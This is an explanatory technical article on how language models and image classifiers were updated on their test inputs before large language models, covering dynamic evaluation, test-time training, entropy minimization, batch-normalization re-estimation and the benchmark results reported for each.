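# Dynamic evaluation and test-time adaptation under distribution shift before large language models

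## What it means to update a model during use

Machine learning usually separates training from use. During training, a program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts well on a large set of examples. Developers then put the model into use. If its weights stay fixed from then on, it is a *static model*. *Test-time adaptation* is the general name for methods that keep changing a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, called test inputs.

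In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues proposed that a neural language model should keep training on the text it had just predicted. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues developed this procedure, called *dynamic evaluation*, into a standalone method in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). Computer vision researchers followed around 2020 with image classifiers that updated themselves on their test images. Some classifiers trained on an auxiliary task made from each image (*test-time training*), and others trained to make more confident predictions (*entropy minimization*).

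The updates discussed here change a model's weights or, in image classifiers, the normalization statistics that go with them. A recurrent network's hidden state changes with every word, and a chatbot stores the conversation so far, but neither counts as an update because the same weights process both. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also excludes such passing states from what it calls test-time learning, though it includes some changes outside the weights, such as entries written to an external memory.

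### Gradient steps and distribution shift

Training proceeds by gradient steps. A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is, and the gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a model with a single weight, w = 3, that predicts w times its input will predict 3 for the input 1. If the correct answer is 2, the loss ½(3 − 2)² is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers w to 2.9 and the loss to 0.405. Training repeats such steps many thousands of times over batches of examples.

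*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Training does not constrain the model on inputs unlike its training examples, so its accuracy can fall sharply. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, correctly classifies 76.1% of ordinary test photographs (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). On copies of the same photographs with added noise, blur, bad weather or compression, its accuracy averages 39.2% (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*).

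The shift isn't always visible. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later test set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. People classify both equally well. But for *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network that misclassified 8.9% of the original test images and 17.4% of the new ones.

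Most work on test-time adaptation assumes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not (Xiao and Snoek, 2024, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*). For example, a photo of a dog taken in fog should still be labeled "dog". Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change, as when a clinic starts to see far more cases of one disease.

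Updating a language model during use can help even when nothing has gone wrong. Krause and colleagues treat each document as a sample from its own slightly different distribution. Training finds the best fixed weights for the whole mixture of documents, but weights fitted to the current document can predict it better, because a word that has occurred once in a document is much more likely to occur there again.

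### The update loop

All the methods run some version of the same loop:

1. An input arrives: a stretch of text, an image or a batch of images.
2. The program computes a loss on it without a human label.
3. A gradient step on that loss changes some or all of the weights.
4. The next input arrives.

The loop does not specify which loss to use, which weights to update, what happens to the changes afterwards, or whether the model predicts before or after step 3.

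Methods update anywhere from a fraction of a percent of a network's weights to all of them. Updating more weights allows larger corrections and larger mistakes. Updating only a few still takes much more memory than prediction alone, because computing a gradient requires storing the network's intermediate results. Niu and colleagues report that ViT-Base, an image model, uses 832 MB for prediction alone and 5,165 MB with Tent, an entropy-minimization method that changes only normalization layers.

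*Episodic updating* discards the changed weights after each input or document, so the model starts each new one with its trained weights. *Online updating* keeps the changes along the *stream*, the sequence of test inputs in order of arrival. This lets the model accumulate evidence about a lasting shift, but errors can accumulate too. In the worst case they lead to *collapse*, when the adapting model becomes less accurate than it would have been without updating. The obvious protection is a *reset*, which restores some or all weights to their values before updating began.

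Papers differ in what they call episodic. *Tempora* (2026), a benchmark study of how useful these methods are under time pressure, calls its evaluation episodic because the model resets between types of image corruption. Within each type, changes carry over from batch to batch, so by the definition above the updating is online with occasional resets.

The order of prediction and update follows largely from the loss. Dynamic evaluation has to predict first because it trains on the same words it is scored on predicting, and training on them beforehand would invalidate the score. Test-time training never receives the true label. Sun and colleagues contrast this with classical online learning, where the label arrives after each prediction. With no label to wait for, they update first and then predict. Tent predicts first to save computation, since the gradient step reuses the work done for the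 prediction, but the update then benefits only the next batch. Updating after the prediction is useless if the model is reset after every input, because no update ever affects a prediction.

### Where the training signal comes from

When human labels are unavailable, researchers have computed the loss from the next word of a text, an auxiliary task built from the input, or the model's own confidence. These signals differ in how much they reveal about the model's errors.

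Dynamic evaluation updates a language model using the true next word. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. This is the same loss as in training, and the answer comes from outside the model, so a confident mistake produces a large correction. Few tasks supply their answers this way. A photograph of a dog, for example, is not followed a moment later by the word "dog". Krause and colleagues therefore restrict dynamic evaluation to predicting and generating sequences. The loss measures only how well the model fits the text, so a false sentence trains it as effectively as a true one. When the model generates the text itself, there is no outside answer, and the update reinforces whatever patterns the model has just produced.

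In one auxiliary task, a program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. No person has to label the image, and the label is always correct because the program did the turning. If the network fails, the layers that extract features are probably handling the image poorly. Predicting the angle correctly is only weak evidence that the network will classify the image correctly, since it can recognize which way up an animal is and still mistake a dog for a cat. The update helps when a change that improves the angle prediction also improves the class prediction. Sun and colleagues found no gain on video frames of airplanes. Most of the frames they inspected had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane against open sky often has no recognizable right way up. The method also requires the network to learn the auxiliary task alongside the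 main one during its original training.

A model can be updated during use to make its own predictions more confident. Confidence is usually measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often correct, which supports using entropy as a training signal. This requires no auxiliary task and no change to the original training, a setting they call *fully* test-time adaptation. But entropy is computed only from the model's own predictions, so reducing it can reinforce a mistake. For example, if a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is correct, an update that changes these to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 cuts the entropy from 1.03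 to 0.11 but raises the loss against the true label from 1.6 to 4.6.

Entropy minimization makes a model more confident in its predictions, so whether it helps depends on how accurate those predictions already are. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Without updates, it misclassified 71.3% of them. Entropy minimization therefore reinforced mostly wrong predictions, and the error rate rose to 79.8%.

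### Fine-tuning and domain adaptation

Two older procedures also adjust a trained model to new data. *Fine-tuning* continues training on labelled examples from the new setting, which someone must first collect and label. *Domain adaptation* needs no labels for the new data, but its standard form trains on the new inputs together with the original labelled data.

| Procedure | Original training data at hand during the change? | Signal from the new data |
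|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Human labels |
| Domain adaptation | Yes | Unlabelled inputs |
| Dynamic evaluation | No | The text itself, once predicted |
| Test-time training | No, but the original training must include the auxiliary task | Auxiliary task on test inputs |
| Fully test-time adaptation | No | The model's own predictions on test inputs |

In domain adaptation, a model adjusting to house numbers also trains on the original labelled handwritten digits, which keep correcting it. On the shift where entropy minimization failed, a domain-adaptation method with both datasets reached an error of 38.7%. A model that updates during use doesn't have the original data to correct it. It has only the weights it learned from that data, and the updates overwrite them.

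The reasons for adapting a model without its training data are practical. Developers often distribute the model alone, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) gives the example of medical records, which privacy can prevent them from sharing. The survey also covers an intermediate case, source-free domain adaptation, in which the model makes several passes over a complete unlabelled test set before giving its final predictions. This suits a finished archive better than a stream, where predictions are needed as the data arrive.

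### Measures and test sets

*Perplexity* is the standard measure of a language model on text outside its training data. It is the exponential of the average loss per word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(word t | earlier words)), for a text of T words

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that occur, the product of these probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If an updated model assigns 1/2 to each of them, the perplexity is 2.

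Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Models that predict single characters are usually scored in bits per character, which is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity per character.

*Word error rate* measures a speech recognizer's errors as the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate its transcript from a correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. Two wrong words and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 30%. A language model affects this rate only by helping the recognizer choose among candidate transcripts, so a large fall in perplexity can bring only a small fall in word error rate.

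For images, most of the evidence comes from two test sets by Hendrycks and Dietterich. *ImageNet-C* starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and *CIFAR-10-C* from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Software applies 15 types of corruption to every image:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
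- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each set. Some papers average over all severities and others report only the most severe, so their error rates are not comparable. Another measure, *mean corruption error*, divides a model's error on each corruption type by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

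Hendrycks and Dietterich meant these images for testing only and asked researchers not to train on them. A model that updates on its test inputs does train on them, though without their labels. Schneider and colleagues defended the practice by arguing that real corruptions persist, such as when a car in a sandstorm receives many sandy images in a row. They proposed reporting adapted scores alongside static ones. Comparisons need to distinguish the two because an adapting model has seen more of the corruption than a static one. The test sets also present shift in an unusually orderly form, with one corruption at a time at constant strength.

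### Batch normalization

Much of the work on images turns on one component of the network. *Batch normalization*, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training, rescales each feature (one of the quantities that a layer computes from the image) by its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, then y = γx̂ + β

The scale γ and the shift β are weights learned by gradient steps, whereas the mean and standard deviation are statistics of the data. During training, these statistics come from the current batch. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced them with fixed values estimated over the training data, so that the output for one image would not depend on the other images in its batch.

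Suppose a feature takes the values 3, 3, 7 and 7 on four training images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Fog then adds 10 to the feature on every image, making the values 13, 13, 17 and 17. If the layer normalizes with the stored training statistics, it outputs 4, 4, 6 and 6, far outside the range the later layers were trained on. The foggy batch has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2, so normalizing with its own statistics gives −1, −1, 1 and 1 again.

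This repair is surprisingly effective for a method that uses no loss and no gradient steps. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated ResNet-50's normalization statistics using all 50,000 images for each corruption and severity, which raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. With batches of eight images, and the stored statistics mixed in to stabilize the estimate, accuracy still reached 48.6%. A method that re-estimates the statistics and also takes gradient steps therefore has to beat re-estimation alone, not just the static model, to show that the gradient steps help.

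The repair depends on the batch resembling the training data in everything except the shift. If all four images are of the kind that gives a 7, the mean is 7 and every normalized value is 0, so the layer has subtracted the information that identified them.

The benefit also shrank when the original training was broader. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of one large network trained only on ImageNet, which cut its mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7. For a network of the same design that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. For a bigger version with the same training, it rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

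## A speech-recognition language model that trained on its test text (2010)

A speech recognizer combines an acoustic model, which proposes words that fit the sound, with a language model, which scores how likely those words are after the ones before them. In 2010 the language model was usually an *n-gram model*, a table of how often each word followed the previous few words in a training text. A *backoff* model is an n-gram model that uses shorter phrases when the table lacks the exact one. Because the table stays fixed, a rare surname gets about the same tiny probability the tenth time a speaker says it as the first.

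### Caches and compressors

A *cache language model* keeps the fixed table and adds a second, temporary one, which counts only recent words. The program mixes the two probabilities:

P(word) = (1 − λ) P_static(word) + λ P_cache(word)

Suppose the static model gives a surname a probability of 0.0001, and the surname makes up 4 of the last 200 words, so the cache gives it 0.02. If the cache's weight λ is 0.1, the mixture gives the surname a probability of about 0.0021, about 21 times the static probability.

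*Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (Kuhn, 1988) proposed a separate cache of up to 200 words for each part of speech. In a preliminary test, giving the noun cache a weight of 0.2 made the nouns that actually occurred 2.3 times as probable on average. A weight of 0.9 relied too heavily on recent text and made them 1.5 times less probable than with no cache.

Three years later, Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues tested a cache in an IBM dictation system (*A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*). The cache cut recognition errors by about 5% near the start of a document and by 24% after 500 words. The speakers corrected the transcript before it entered the cache, and the program emptied the cache before each new document.

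Neural text compressors went further and updated a network's weights as they processed text. Such a compressor predicts what comes next in a file, then uses about −log₂ p bits to record what actually came next, where p is the probability it had predicted for that event. An event with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit and an event with 1/16 takes four, so better predictions make smaller files.

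Mahoney (2000), in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, built a network that takes a gradient step after every bit of the file. The decompressor recovers the bits in the same order and repeats the same steps, so at each bit it has the same weights the compressor had. Training on a bit before predicting it would break this, because the decompressor does not have that bit yet. The size of the compressed file therefore measures how well the network predicts while it learns.

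Mahoney gave the network a learning rate that fell as evidence built up, plus a constant term so that recent text always kept some influence. A falling rate alone would suit text whose statistics never changed. In *Alice in Wonderland*, however, a given context was often followed by a long run of zeros and later by a long run of ones, so the latest bits predicted the next one better than the long-run average did. The combined rate compressed the book to 2.301 bits per character, against 2.330 with the falling rate alone and 2.466 with a constant rate alone. A larger network reached 2.129, compared with 2.848 for the standard program gzip and 2.055 for the best compressor in the comparison.

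### One gradient step per word

In 2010, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues brought this kind of learning to speech recognition in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. They used a recurrent network with one hidden layer. At each step, the network takes the latest word and its previous hidden state, computes a new hidden state, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

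The network first trains on the training text, usually for 10 to 20 passes, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and halves when progress stalls. In the version Mikolov and colleagues called "dynamic", the network then continues training on the test text, taking one gradient step after each word it predicts. It goes through the test text only once, with the learning rate fixed at 0.1.

For the weights between the hidden layer and the output, the step is

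v_jk ← v_jk + 0.1 × s_j × (d_k − y_k)

Here s_j is the activity of hidden unit j, y_k is the probability the network assigned to word k, and d_k is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for all others. Suppose 40 hidden units each have an activity of 0.5, and the network assigns a surname a probability of 0.01. When the surname occurs, its score in that context rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 40 × 0.5² = 0.99. This multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so if the same context returns, the surname's probability is about 0.026. Activities in this network are always positive, so the surname's score also rises somewhat in every other context, as it would with a cache.

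Mikolov and colleagues argued that a new name should be stored in the weights because the hidden state changes too quickly to hold it. Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues later found evidence for this in *Recurrent Neural Network based Language Modeling in Meeting Recognition* (2011). Clearing the hidden state before every utterance raised the word error rate by only 0.1 percentage points on each of two test sets, so the state had evidently carried very little from one sentence to the next.

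If "dog" occurs often in the test text, a cache of word counts raises the probability of "dog" alone. Mikolov and colleagues pointed out that updating the weights of a network that has learned that "dog" and "cat" are related will raise the probability of "cat" as well. This happens because the gradient step also changes the weights leading into the hidden layer. The change pushes the hidden state in a direction that favours "dog", which also makes words with similar output weights more probable.

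### Newspaper sentences and meetings

The first tests used sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each utterance, the recognizer listed its 100 best candidate transcripts, and the language model helped choose among them. Mikolov and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks, and in some tests they also mixed in a backoff model trained on far more text.

| Test | Measure | Static | Dynamic |
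|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, development set, networks alone | Perplexity | 151 | 128 |
| Newspaper, development set, networks alone | Word error rate | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Newspaper, development set, with backoff model | Word error rate | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Newspaper, evaluation set, with backoff model | Word error rate | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Meetings, with backoff model | Word error rate | 23.3% | 22.8% |

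Updating cut perplexity by 15% but removed less than 3% of the recognition errors. One limit was the list of candidate transcriptions, since even a perfect choice from every list would have left 6.1% of the words wrong on the development set. The updates also differed, because the networks trained on correct text when Mikolov and colleagues measured perplexity and on the recognizer's imperfect output when they measured word errors.

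On the evaluation set, updating the networks made recognition slightly worse than leaving them static. Mikolov and colleagues thought this was probably because the sentences in this set were not consecutive. After a sentence about oil prices, an update makes words about oil more probable, which helps if the next sentence continues the article but hurts if it comes from an unrelated one.

The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by reordering the sentences. The sets were also small, with 333 sentences for development and 465 for evaluation. Mikolov's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (2012), noted that word error rates on small sets can vary by half a percentage point. By that standard, the gain of 0.3 points on the development set could be noise, but the loss of 0.8 points on the evaluation set probably was not.

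A later result on the same evaluation set suggests that disconnected sentences don't rule out adaptation. For his thesis, Mikolov used a network to transcribe the whole set, retrained it on the resulting transcripts, and then scored the candidates again. The error rate fell from 14.5% to 14.2%. Retraining on the whole set at once doesn't require each sentence to help predict the next. However, this network had trained on more text than the 2010 networks, so the comparison with them isn't controlled.

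The meeting recordings suited word-by-word updating better, because people in a meeting stay on a subject for a while. Mikolov and colleagues compared static and dynamic versions of seven setups, which used networks of different sizes, either alone or mixed with a large backoff model. Updating lowered the error rate in all seven, by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

In *Online Representation Learning in Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Rei (2015) later designed a model for sentences that do not follow one another. A single sentence contains little to learn from, and most of its words won't occur in it again. Rei therefore kept the network's weights fixed and updated only a short vector that fed into the output layer, resetting it at the start of each sentence. On shuffled Wikipedia sentences, adding a vector of 35 numbers lowered perplexity from 102.5 to 90.3, whereas enlarging the static network's layers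 by 35 units lowered it only to 95.7. Image classifiers later had difficulty with the opposite ordering, in which neighbouring images all belong to one class.

### Training on recognition errors

When a speech recognizer is in use, its language model trains on the recognizer's best guess at the next word, because the true word is not available.

If a speaker mentions the city of Brno and the recognizer writes "Bruno", the update makes "Bruno" more probable. The language model then favours the wrong word more strongly the next time the speaker says "Brno", and if the recognizer chooses it again, another update reinforces it. Caches have the same weakness. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, found that caching did not reduce word errors when the cache held the recognizer's output. It increased errors when he had chosen the mixing weights using correct text, presumably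 because those weights gave the cache too much influence. The gains that Jelinek and colleagues reported had depended on speakers correcting the transcript.

The audio still provides some outside information, because a transcript has to fit the recording as well as the language model. This may be why updating helped with the meetings even though nearly a quarter of the transcribed words were wrong. Mikolov suggested another reason, that a network adapts more smoothly than a table of counts. None of the tests updated a network on corrected transcripts, so they don't show how much the errors reduced the gain.

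The candidate transcripts of an utterance are nearly identical, so training the network on one raises the probability it assigns to the next, whether or not the next is correct. To compare them fairly, the program has to restore the weights after scoring each candidate. This made exact dynamic updating slow, and for some later experiments Mikolov instead retrained the network on finished transcripts, which was simpler.

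### Overwritten weights

Mikolov also warned in the thesis that a network updated on ambiguous data for many steps "can rewrite its own weights with meaningless information". When ordinary text returns, the network no longer has the knowledge to predict it.

Mikolov thought n-gram models were safer because each prediction uses only a few of their parameters. A garbled phrase added to an n-gram table changes the counts for that phrase and little else. In a network, all words share the hidden layer, and a single gradient step changes the output weights of the whole vocabulary. Because of this sharing, training on "dog" can improve predictions for "cat", but training on garbled text can also damage predictions about unrelated subjects.

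The Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, showed a small sign of forgetting. Updating lowered a network's perplexity from 124.7 to 123.2. But when Mikolov mixed the network with a backoff model and a cache, the updated version did slightly worse than the static one, at 98.0 against 97.5. He reasoned that the cache already supplied much of what the network learned from the test text, while the updates had made the network forget some of its training. This also weakens the case for the "dog" and "cat" effect, since updating added nothing useful beyond a cache on this text. The test text had only 82,000 words, too few to show what would happen after millions of updates.

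One of Mikolov's remedies for forgetting was to mix the updated network's predictions with those of a static copy. An even mixture gives the actual word at least half the probability that the static copy gives it, so the mixture's perplexity is at most twice the static copy's, however poorly the updated network predicts.

The static networks also improved accuracy. On the Penn Treebank, a mixture of several kinds of neural language model had a perplexity of 93.2. Removing the updated networks raised it to 99.4, and removing the static versions of the same networks raised it to 95.5. Mixing also made faster updating useful. A learning rate of 0.1 usually worked best for a network alone, but adding networks that updated at 0.5 lowered the perplexity of Mikolov's largest mixture from 83.5 to 80.5. Adjusting the mixing weights during the test lowered it to 79.4. Mikolov reasoned that the static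 model may predict better for several sentences after a sudden change of topic, whereas the updated one does better when names keep recurring. Krause and colleagues later used the trained weights differently, pulling the updated weights back towards them at every step.

Mikolov's other remedy was to adapt the network to each session separately. Kombrink and colleagues tested this by retraining a network for one pass over the recognizer's transcripts and then scoring the candidates again. Retraining a separate copy for each meeting worked slightly better than retraining one network on all the transcripts. On a set of eight meetings, the single network raised the error rate from 19.6% to 19.7%, while the separate copies lowered it to 19.4%. On a second set of ten meetings, the single network lowered the rate from 16.9% to 16.8%, and the separate copies lowered it to 16.6%. Starting each meeting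 from the original weights amounts to a reset, and here the program was given the boundaries between meetings.

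## Dynamic evaluation with a pull back to the trained weights (2018)

Mikolov limited forgetting by mixing an updated network's predictions with those of a static copy. Krause and three colleagues at the University of Edinburgh limited it within the update itself, by moving each weight slightly back towards its trained value after every gradient step. They released the method in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018.

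They treated each document as a sample from its own local distribution, P_l. Training fits the weights to the global distribution, P_g, which is the average of the local ones, each weighted by how common it is:

P_g(x) = ∫ P(l) P_l(x) dl

Here l stands for a particular kind of text, such as football reports. The local distribution can change within a document, and many test sets join documents without marking the boundaries. The effect of old updates therefore has to fade without any signal that the subject has changed.

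### Building the update rule

The 2010 method took a gradient step after every word. Krause and colleagues instead cut the text into segments of five words, or 20 characters for character-level models. The model predicts a whole segment with fixed weights, then takes one gradient step on that segment's loss. This gradient includes the effect of earlier words in the segment on the predictions of later ones, which a one-word step leaves out. Five-word segments also require only a fifth as many updates.

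They then added the pull towards the trained weights, called a decay term:

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η ∇L(s_i) + λ(θ_g − θ_{i−1})

The model predicts segment s_i with weights θ_{i−1} and the next segment with θ_i. Here θ_g denotes the trained weights, η the learning rate, and λ the decay rate, which is between 0 and 1. After every segment, the last term moves the current weights a small fraction λ of the way back to the trained weights.

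The final change gives each weight its own step size. Some weights have large gradients on almost any text, while others, such as those for a rare name, have almost none until the name occurs. Krause and colleagues measured this on the training data by averaging each weight's squared gradient over N batches:

MS_g = (1/N) Σ (∇L_k)²

The full rule divides each gradient by the square root of this average, and adjusts the decay too:

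θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η ∇L(s_i) / (√MS_g + ε) + λ(θ_g − θ_{i−1}) ⊙ R

R = √MS_g / average(√MS_g), capped at 1/λ

The small constant ε prevents division by numbers near zero, and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. R averages about 1 across the network. Weights with large gradients in training have a larger R, so they return to their trained values faster, because they are presumed to affect the network's behaviour more. The cap stops any weight from overshooting its trained value.

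RMSprop, a standard training method, also divides by the typical size of past gradients, but those gradients would come from the test text. Krause's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Neural Architectures for Sequence Modeling* (2019), compared RMSprop with step sizes based on the training data, using validation text from the Penn Treebank and no decay term. The static network had a perplexity of 59.7, and plain gradient steps lowered it to 54.7. RMSprop lowered it only to 54.4 after careful tuning, while step sizes based on the training data lowered it to 52.7.

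Computing the averages from only 1% of the training data worked just as well, so having more data did not explain the difference. Krause then ran RMSprop with gradient sizes taken from a different stretch of text, and perplexity fell to 52.6. The problem evidently came from measuring gradients on the same text the model was adapting to. When a rare name keeps recurring, the gradients for its weights are large, so RMSprop takes smaller steps on those weights just when the name has become worth learning.

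### The rule applied to one weight

Take a weight with a trained value of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.02, and leave out the scaling. Suppose its gradient g is −1 on every segment, so that each step raises it by 0.01. Without decay, the weight would reach 1.5 after 100 segments and 10.5 after 1,000. With decay, its deviation from the trained value, d, follows

d_i = (1 − λ) d_{i−1} − ηg

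The deviation stops growing when the decay removes as much as the gradient adds, which happens when its size reaches ηg/λ (ignoring the sign). Here that is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the weight approaches 1.0. It covers half the distance to 1.0 in about 34 segments. If the subject then changes and the gradient drops to zero, the deviation shrinks by 2% per segment, halving about every 34 segments, or 170 words.

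The value 0.02 is illustrative but realistic. In Krause's code repository, *dynamic-evaluation* (2017), the recommended settings for one network are 0.02 on the Penn Treebank and 0.008 on a Wikipedia test set, both with 20-word segments. For a weight with R = 1, these give half-lives of about 690 and 1,700 words.

Decay also limits the effect of noise. Suppose the gradients average zero but vary independently from segment to segment with standard deviation σ. Without decay, the weight drifts at random and is typically 100ησ from its trained value after 10,000 segments. With a decay rate of 0.02, that distance levels off at about 5ησ.

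The rule limits how far the weights can move, but if the learning rate is high enough relative to the decay rate, they can still settle at values that ruin the predictions. Decay also works against useful changes. It keeps pulling the weights back towards their trained values even when the text has moved permanently to a new subject.

### What each change contributed

Krause and colleagues added the changes one at a time to two networks. The first was a plain LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that help its hidden state keep information for longer. The second was AWD-LSTM, a stronger version with better protection against overfitting, introduced in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017). They tested on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with two million training words. The table gives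 test perplexities, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Update rule | Plain LSTM, Penn Treebank | AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | AWD-LSTM, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 85.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 |
| 2010 method | 76.2 | 53.5 | 49.0 |
| Five-word segments | 75.6 | 53.3 | 48.8 |
| Decay | 74.8 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| Scaled step sizes | 72.2 | 52.0 | 44.7 |
| Scaled decay (full rule) | 71.7 | 51.1 | 44.3 |

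Most of the improvement came from simply updating the weights during evaluation. On the plain LSTM, the 2010 method accounts for 9.4 of the 13.9 points, far more than the 1.5 points gained in Mikolov's thesis. Krause and colleagues attributed the larger gain to their tuning. They chose the learning rate on validation text, which takes one pass through that text for each value tried, and they suspected that poor tuning explained the mixed results of earlier work. The networks also differed, so the comparison with Mikolov's result is not controlled.

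Adding the decay term lowered perplexity by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and none of the versions without it collapsed. The WikiText-2 test text has about 244,000 words, so the 2010 method made roughly that many updates without any pull back to the trained weights, and it still predicted far better than the static network. The average over the whole text shows no sign of a decline, though it could hide one near the end. These experiments therefore show that decay improves predictions, but not that it prevents collapse.

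When the boundaries between sequences are known, a model can return to its trained weights at each boundary instead of decaying toward them gradually. Krause applied dynamic evaluation to a network that predicted musical notes, restoring the trained weights after each song and setting the decay rate to zero because a song's patterns usually last until it ends. On a collection of folk tunes with many repeated motifs, the loss per time step fell from 1.96 to 1.27. On Bach chorales, which are shorter and give the network less to adapt to, it fell only from 5.28 to 5.11.

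### Comparison with the neural cache

The main competitor was a modern form of the cache. The word "tiger" makes up 2.8% of Wikipedia's article on tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, as Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, pointed out. A cache of word counts makes "tiger" more probable at every position in the article. Their *neural cache* also takes the context into account. It stores each recent word together with the hidden state that came just before it, and favours words whose stored state resembles the current one:

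P_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(ω h_t · h_i), summed over the earlier positions i that w followed

Here h_t is the current hidden state, h_i is a stored one, and ω sets how much their resemblance matters. The program then mixes these probabilities with the network's own, as older caches do, without changing any weights. On an ordinary LSTM, the neural cache lowered perplexity from 82.3 to 72.1 on the Penn Treebank and from 99.3 to 68.9 on WikiText-2.

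With AWD-LSTM, Merity and colleagues reached perplexities of 52.8 and 52.0 on these test sets using the neural cache, against 51.1 and 44.3 for dynamic evaluation, but these results come from separately trained copies of the network. Krause and colleagues also tried both methods on a single network trained on 17 million words of Wikipedia text. Its perplexity was 87.5 without adaptation, 75.1 with the cache and 70.3 with dynamic evaluation. They tuned two settings for the cache but only the learning rate for dynamic evaluation, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain dynamic evaluation's lead.

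Krause then separated words that had already occurred in a WikiText-2 passage from words occurring for the first time:

| Average loss per word | Static | Neural cache | Dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word already seen in the passage | 3.24 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Word new to the passage | 6.92 | 7.06 | 6.99 |

The cache and dynamic evaluation both improve predictions of repeated words and worsen predictions of new ones overall, because raising the probability of some words lowers that of others. The cache lowers the probability of every new word, but dynamic evaluation raised it for 42.6% of them.

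Some of those were probably words related to ones the model had just read, as Mikolov and colleagues had predicted with their example of "dog" and "cat". To check whether an update helps related words, Krause and colleagues updated a network on a segment containing the word "production" and then repeated the prediction at the same position. "Production" became about 11 times as probable, "construction" 3.6 times and "filming" 2.2 times, while the median word in the vocabulary became about half as probable. This was an easy test, with a single example and an identical context. The average loss on new words also rose, so the gains for related words did not make up for worse predictions of the rest.

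### Why the order of articles matters

The full rule cut AWD-LSTM's perplexity by 33% on WikiText-2 but by only 11% on the Penn Treebank. One likely reason is that WikiText-2 keeps its articles whole and unshuffled.

For a small learning rate, a plain gradient step on passage a changes the loss on passage b by about

−η ∇L(a) · ∇L(b)

The step therefore helps with b when the two gradients point in similar directions. Krause observed that neighbouring passages in WikiText-2 tend to have more similar gradients than passages chosen at random. One article about football, for example, repeats the names "Gambia" and "Tunisia" and words about matches and winning. Shuffling the sentences of many articles together would recreate the 2010 problem of disconnected newspaper sentences, and decay would also erase part of each update before the next sentence about Gambia.

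Vocabulary size may also matter. WikiText-2's vocabulary has 33,000 words, while the Penn Treebank version has only 10,000, so Penn Treebank has fewer rare names for a model to learn from the test text. Krause and colleagues offered both explanations but didn't shuffle the articles to measure how much each contributed.

### Whether dynamic and static scores are comparable

A small example shows why scoring each segment before updating on it is enough to keep the score valid.

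Suppose texts contain only the letters A and B, and the trained model gives each a probability of 0.5. After each letter, an update raises that letter's probability to 0.7. If the model scores each letter before updating on it, the texts AA and BB each get 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while AB and BA each get 0.15. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the model can make repetitive texts more probable only by making the others less probable. If it updated on each letter before scoring it, whichever letter came would get 0.7. The values for A and B would then add up to 1.4, so they would not be valid probabilities and would not measure how well the model predicts.

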